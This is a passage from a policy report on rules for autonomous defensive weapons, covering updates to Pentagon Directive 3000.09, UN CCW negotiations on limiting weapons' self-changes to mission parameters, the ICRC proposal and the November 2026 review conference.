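
The same order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never been on a fixed schedule before. An annual review is much more frequent than the one major revision in the previous 14 years, but still slow compared with the software updates that some weapons receive every few weeks.

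CSIS wants the new version of the directive to treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system. That would help with Golden Dome, where the important choices may happen in a network rather than in any single interceptor. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also argues for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

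Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". The full Senate had not taken up the bill by 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and the bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass a final version by 3 January 2027. A statute would prevent the Pentagon from dropping the phrase on its own, but officials would still have to decide what level of judgement is appropriate for a gun that has four seconds to fire.

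## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US military. Governments have discussed international rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In November the parties set aside two years to develop an international instrument, which may or may not be binding.

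The September text covers defensive weapons. It also appears to limit how far a weapon may change its own mission, although the United States, China and Israel objected to this.

### Defence counts as attack

Rules about attacks also apply to purely defensive weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on targeting, defines attacks in article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A Patriot crew that fires at an enemy aircraft is therefore carrying out an attack, whichever side started the war.

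Article 51 of Additional Protocol I bans attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. It also bans attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a battery intercepts a missile above a town, its crew must weigh the harm from falling debris against the damage the missile would do. That choice is usually easy, but it is harder when the object they are tracking might be an airliner. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though many of its rules also bind them as customary law.

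The law of war doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. Its principle of distinction separates military targets from civilians but doesn't separate friends from enemies, so it gives little protection to pilots like those whom Patriot crews shot down in 2003. The law also applies only in armed conflict, so it didn't cover the Taiwanese frigate that destroyed a civilian jet during an exercise in 1994.

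Lawyers disagree about when an autonomous weapon's attack begins, a dispute that Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, sets out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that this person must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. In *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack.

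Suppose a captain switches a gun to automatic at noon and leaves it on until two. In the ICRC's view, the captain is responsible at noon for everything the gun might shoot. The captain can take on that responsibility if the gun's rules are fixed and the sea is empty. If the gun could rewrite its rules at one o'clock, the captain would need a limit on what the gun could change.

Sari objects that nobody can confirm a target before there is one. People can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. The machine has to do that last check, and people may delegate it only if they can anticipate how the machine will perform. This seems a better description of a long-range defence in crowded airspace. But people then need test results to anticipate the machine's performance, and adaptation can make those results out of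 date.

Drafts in the UN talks included one clause that limited changes to a weapon's mission and another that required predictable and reliable behaviour. The limit on changes seems to have remained after the final negotiations, but the wording on predictability and reliability did not.

### Which weapons the text covers

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Phalanx does this in automatic mode. The gun is meant for missiles with nobody aboard, but the draft also includes weapons that only damage or destroy objects.

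On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair stated for the record how the group understood this description. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software, he said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. A missile defence system is therefore not excluded for being defensive. A Patriot battery would seem to count even when its crew use the semi-automatic mode, because it can still fire by itself.

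The text does not cover a weapon if people have chosen its specific target or group of targets. In the United Nations transcripts, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway gives as examples a vehicle with a known licence plate and a convoy of tanks on a particular road. Choosing a category, such as enemy vehicles in general, is not enough to exclude the weapon.

Under this test, the text covers a ship's gun that fires at any fast-approaching object. It may not cover Ukraine's automated interceptor, because the operator picks a particular Shahed on a screen before launch. If the interceptor locked on to a friendly drone by mistake, the ordinary law of war would still apply, but the additional measures in the text might not.

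The December draft also allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Türkiye noted in September that the description was still open to future understandings, so a state that wants an exemption for defensive weapons can ask for one again.

### What happened to the limit on adaptation

Under the December draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft doesn't define mission parameters, but a neighbouring clause lists the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These are the limits an owner can put on any automatic defence, except for the rate of fire, which the clause doesn't list.

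By the final session, the clause allowed a substantial change only if a human carried it out or authorised it. The United Arab Emirates supported this version, but a United Nations transcript records objections from several other states:

- Israel argued that lawful updates can happen within limits set in advance, without anyone's involvement at the time. It wanted to forbid only changes that would violate international humanitarian law (IHL).
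- China feared that the clause could require constant human control.
- The United States called it problematic in both practice and law.
- Belgium found it too weak, because the human could be someone who works for the manufacturer. It wanted approval from a human operating the system.

Israel has a point, since a defence facing a new kind of jamming may need to change faster than anyone can approve. But its wording would have added almost nothing, because using a weapon in a way that violates IHL is already illegal. Belgium's wording would have closed a loophole, but it would also have made it harder for engineers to update an aircraft in flight, because the pilot would have had to approve each important update.

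On 3 September the chair circulated a new draft. According to another United Nations transcript, he said it used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. The next day Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to still allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had previously authorised.

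Türkiye would have had little need to say this if the limit had been removed, so some version of it is probably in the adopted report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Israel and the United Arab Emirates left out the words on machine learning when they quoted the clause that week, so those words may have been cut. Cutting them would matter little if the clause covers every change a system makes to its own mission, whatever the method.

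The table shows how such a limit would probably apply to the kinds of adaptation found in defensive weapons.

| Change | Does the limit restrict it? |
|---|---|
| A tracking filter raises its gain | No, because the permitted targets stay the same |
| A radar learns which waveforms escape jamming | Probably not, although poorer tracks could change what the system shoots |
| Engineers install new software overnight | Hardly, because people have authorised the change |
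| A gun learns to fire at slower objects | Yes, if the change is material |
| Golden Dome's software raises its own level of automation | Unclear, because a commander may have approved the rule for raising it |

In the last case, a commander who approves in advance a rule for changing the parameters has in one sense authorised the change, but may not know when it will happen or how far it will go. Approving a range would be safer. For example, a captain could let the software set the minimum target speed anywhere between 150 and 250 metres a second, once testers have checked the whole range.

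The word "material" has a weakness of its own, because small changes add up. Suppose a gun may fire only at objects faster than 200 metres a second, and nobody considers a 5 per cent change material. If the software lowers the limit by 5 per cent 20 times, it becomes

200 × 0.95^20 ≈ 72 metres a second

which is about the speed of a landing airliner. The owner can prevent this by comparing each new value with the one a person last approved, instead of with the one just before it.

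### Predictability and the number of shots

The group's July 2026 draft required a weapon's targeting functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to a United Nations transcript, Chile complained on 3 September that explainability no longer had the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability, while Peru still praised the requirements on those three. Human Rights Watch says that the adopted report contains none of the four, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. According to the chair's later summary, the report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

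The drafts called only for adequate predictability, which should not be misread as forbidding a radar that changes frequency at random or a ship's gun whose next shot nobody can foresee. They also included a separate ban on using a LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Under that ban, the weapon's effects must be kept within bounds, but nobody has to predict each action.

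The removal of "reliable" is harder to defend. A weapon can comply with every limit on time and area and still select the wrong target too often. Without an agreed requirement of reliability, one state can more easily field an adaptive defence after 30 error-free trials while another insists on 3,000.

The chair's proposals for the final week also dropped the December draft's limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed this. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back, even though the broader phrase "scale of the operation" arguably covered it. Norway said that requiring new approval after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions.

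Norway's argument is especially strong for defences that an enemy is trying to deceive, because jamming can't change a count of shots. The main military objection is that a crew facing a saturation attack of 20 missiles can't stop after ten to ask for permission. But the December draft didn't specify a number, so a commander could have set the limit to match the largest raid the ship was likely to face.

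### Is existing law enough?

Russia said at a preparatory meeting in September that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Israel, too, considers existing law sufficient.

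One advantage of this position is that IHL requires results without prescribing methods, so it needs no revision when engineers replace a fixed rule with a neural network. A list of technical limits could become obsolete as quickly as some of Ukraine's drone defences have. Russia adds that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, which is plausible for a system that stops a missile heading for a city.

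But IHL doesn't specify how much evidence a state needs before it trusts a weapon that adapts. Austria warned at the same meeting that states would develop a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" without clearer law. This seems to be happening already, since delegates disagreed over whether the text should require people to be able to stop a weapon.

The United States opposed new rules, but its delegate named three measures that the existing rules on attacks always require: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. The United States also asked for firmer wording on civilian harm. The chair's text required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, and the United States wanted it to say that they should actually limit them.

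It was less willing to require that people be able to cancel or redirect an attack, and proposed this only "to the extent feasible". That qualification is realistic for a gun that has four seconds to fire. But a state could build a weapon nobody can stop and then argue that stopping it isn't feasible.

Air defence came up in a dispute over Ireland's proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that incoming threats leave only seconds, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway, which supported much of the proposal, said it didn't require constant control, only that people could apply a judgement whenever the law required them to make one. Pakistan thought the distinction between care and capacity was crucial, because a commander can act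 with great care and still be unable to restrain the weapon.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether "operation" means a single engagement or the whole time a weapon is on automatic. A person can do very little during a four-second engagement, but a gun may stay on automatic for hours, and a supervisor can switch it off when a friendly aircraft approaches. Most defences in service could meet a rule that required a working off switch and someone at the control panel. Such a rule might have prevented the Taiwanese frigate's accident.

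Some states wanted much stricter limits. Sri Lanka opposed any mention of indirect control and argued that letting algorithms operate without continuous oversight undermines the law. Taken literally, this position could rule out the automatic modes that ships rely on to defend against fast missiles.

### The case for a treaty

In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By September the total was 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its members. Austria argued that only negotiations with a clear aim, not another round of discussion, would settle the remaining disputes.

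Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns that armed forces are already testing and deploying these weapons. An army that has built its plans around a weapon will resist giving it up. The groups also blame the long stalemate on states that used the consensus rule to block progress. They wanted the parties to allow only one year for negotiating a protocol.

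A binding protocol would have the legal force that the September text lacks. Türkiye accepted that text only on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and said that words such as "must" reflected duties each state already had. If other states read it the same way, a limit on mission parameters is only advice unless existing law requires it.

The owners of many advanced defences may not join a treaty. It could still bind dozens of other states, including some that buy defences from the United States and Russia, and manufacturers might plausibly find it simpler to build the limits into every version. But a large military power that wanted different software could order it.

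### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC wants new law that would still allow much of missile defence. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two main additions to the group's text. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the rest to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

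Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A civilian bus becomes one by use while it is carrying soldiers. An autonomous weapon authorized to attack that bus might strike after the soldiers have got off and civilians have boarded. Automatic fire at missiles avoids this kind of error because a missile remains a military objective throughout its flight.

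Limiting fire to objects that are military by nature doesn't prevent recognition errors. The rule would not have protected the Tornado that Patriot's computer misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, because such missiles are military by nature.

Drones are a harder case for the ICRC's rule. A Shahed is military by nature, but a commercial quadcopter that soldiers use for scouting may be a military objective only by use, because hobbyists fly the same model. A fully automatic defence against small drones might therefore break the rule unless it could recognise military types, which in Ukraine change every few weeks. Soldiers under attack from converted commercial drones would find this restriction dangerous. It makes more sense near an airport or a city, where a small drone is more likely to be harmless and there may be time to ask a person.

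The ICRC says that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but it doesn't insist that they control the weapon directly from moment to moment. For an adaptive defence, this means that a radar may change its waveforms freely, but the system's owner must still know what it can hit, where and for how long.

### Could the rules exempt defensive weapons?

An exemption for defensive weapons would have some merit. These weapons mostly shoot at objects, and they protect civilians as well as soldiers. A state under missile attack might reject any agreement that could restrict them, and the consensus rule would let it block the whole text. But an exemption needs a definition of "defensive", and each of the obvious definitions has serious problems.

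| Definition | Clear case | Problem case |
|---|---|---|
| **By target:** it shoots only at incoming weapons | Iron Dome firing at a rocket | The same type of missile can often hit aircraft as well |
| **By place:** it protects a ship, a base or home territory | Phalanx protecting its own ship | Golden Dome could hit a missile over China |
| **By purpose:** its owner uses it only for defence | A battery guarding a city | The same battery can protect an invading army |

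A definition by target is the most promising because it concerns what the weapon does. Many interceptors can hit both missiles and aircraft, so the definition would have to describe which targets the software permits. An inspector might confirm that a battery's software allows automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, but an update could add other targets the next day. The exemption would therefore need a limit on modifications, which is one of the rules that would not apply to an exempt weapon.

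Limits on where a weapon is used work reasonably well for short-range guns. Phalanx rounds can travel about 5.5 km, so they can reach roughly 95 square kilometres around the ship. An interceptor with a range of 100 km can reach more than 31,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Belgium. A launcher may therefore threaten airliners over several other countries without ever leaving its own. A ship can also carry its defences to another country's coast.

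Purpose is the weakest test because it depends on the owner's intentions, which can change even if the weapon doesn't. Since 2022 Russia has fired S-300 missiles, built for air defence, at ground targets in Ukraine. A purely defensive shield can also support an attack, and China worries that American interceptors could do this. Article 49 makes these arguments unnecessary by treating violence the same way in offence and defence, and so does the chair's emphasis on capability.

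Combining the tests, as the US exemption does, works better. But the US exemption only lets a weapon skip the senior review, whereas an international one could exempt a weapon from all the new rules, including any limit on how it adapts.

Most existing defensive weapons don't need an exemption. The ICRC notes that the measures in the group's text reflect how armed forces already use weapons, including autonomous ones. Phalanx already has limits on its targets and an off switch, so a crew that set a time limit for automatic mode would satisfy most of the December draft's practical measures. It would be simpler to keep defensive weapons under the rules, write a shorter list of duties for those that fire only at uncrewed munitions, and require human approval for any wider range of targets.

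### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their five-yearly review conference. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. A majority at the conference also wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to a Swiss broadcaster's report in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop".

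The talks finished in the early hours of 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that an expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026.

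The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Whether the mandate uses the word "negotiate" matters less than the consensus rule, since negotiations on a protocol could also have ended in deadlock. The new mandate commits the parties to work on an instrument, which the previous one did not. But any party, including the United States and Russia, can still block a binding protocol if the experts recommend one.
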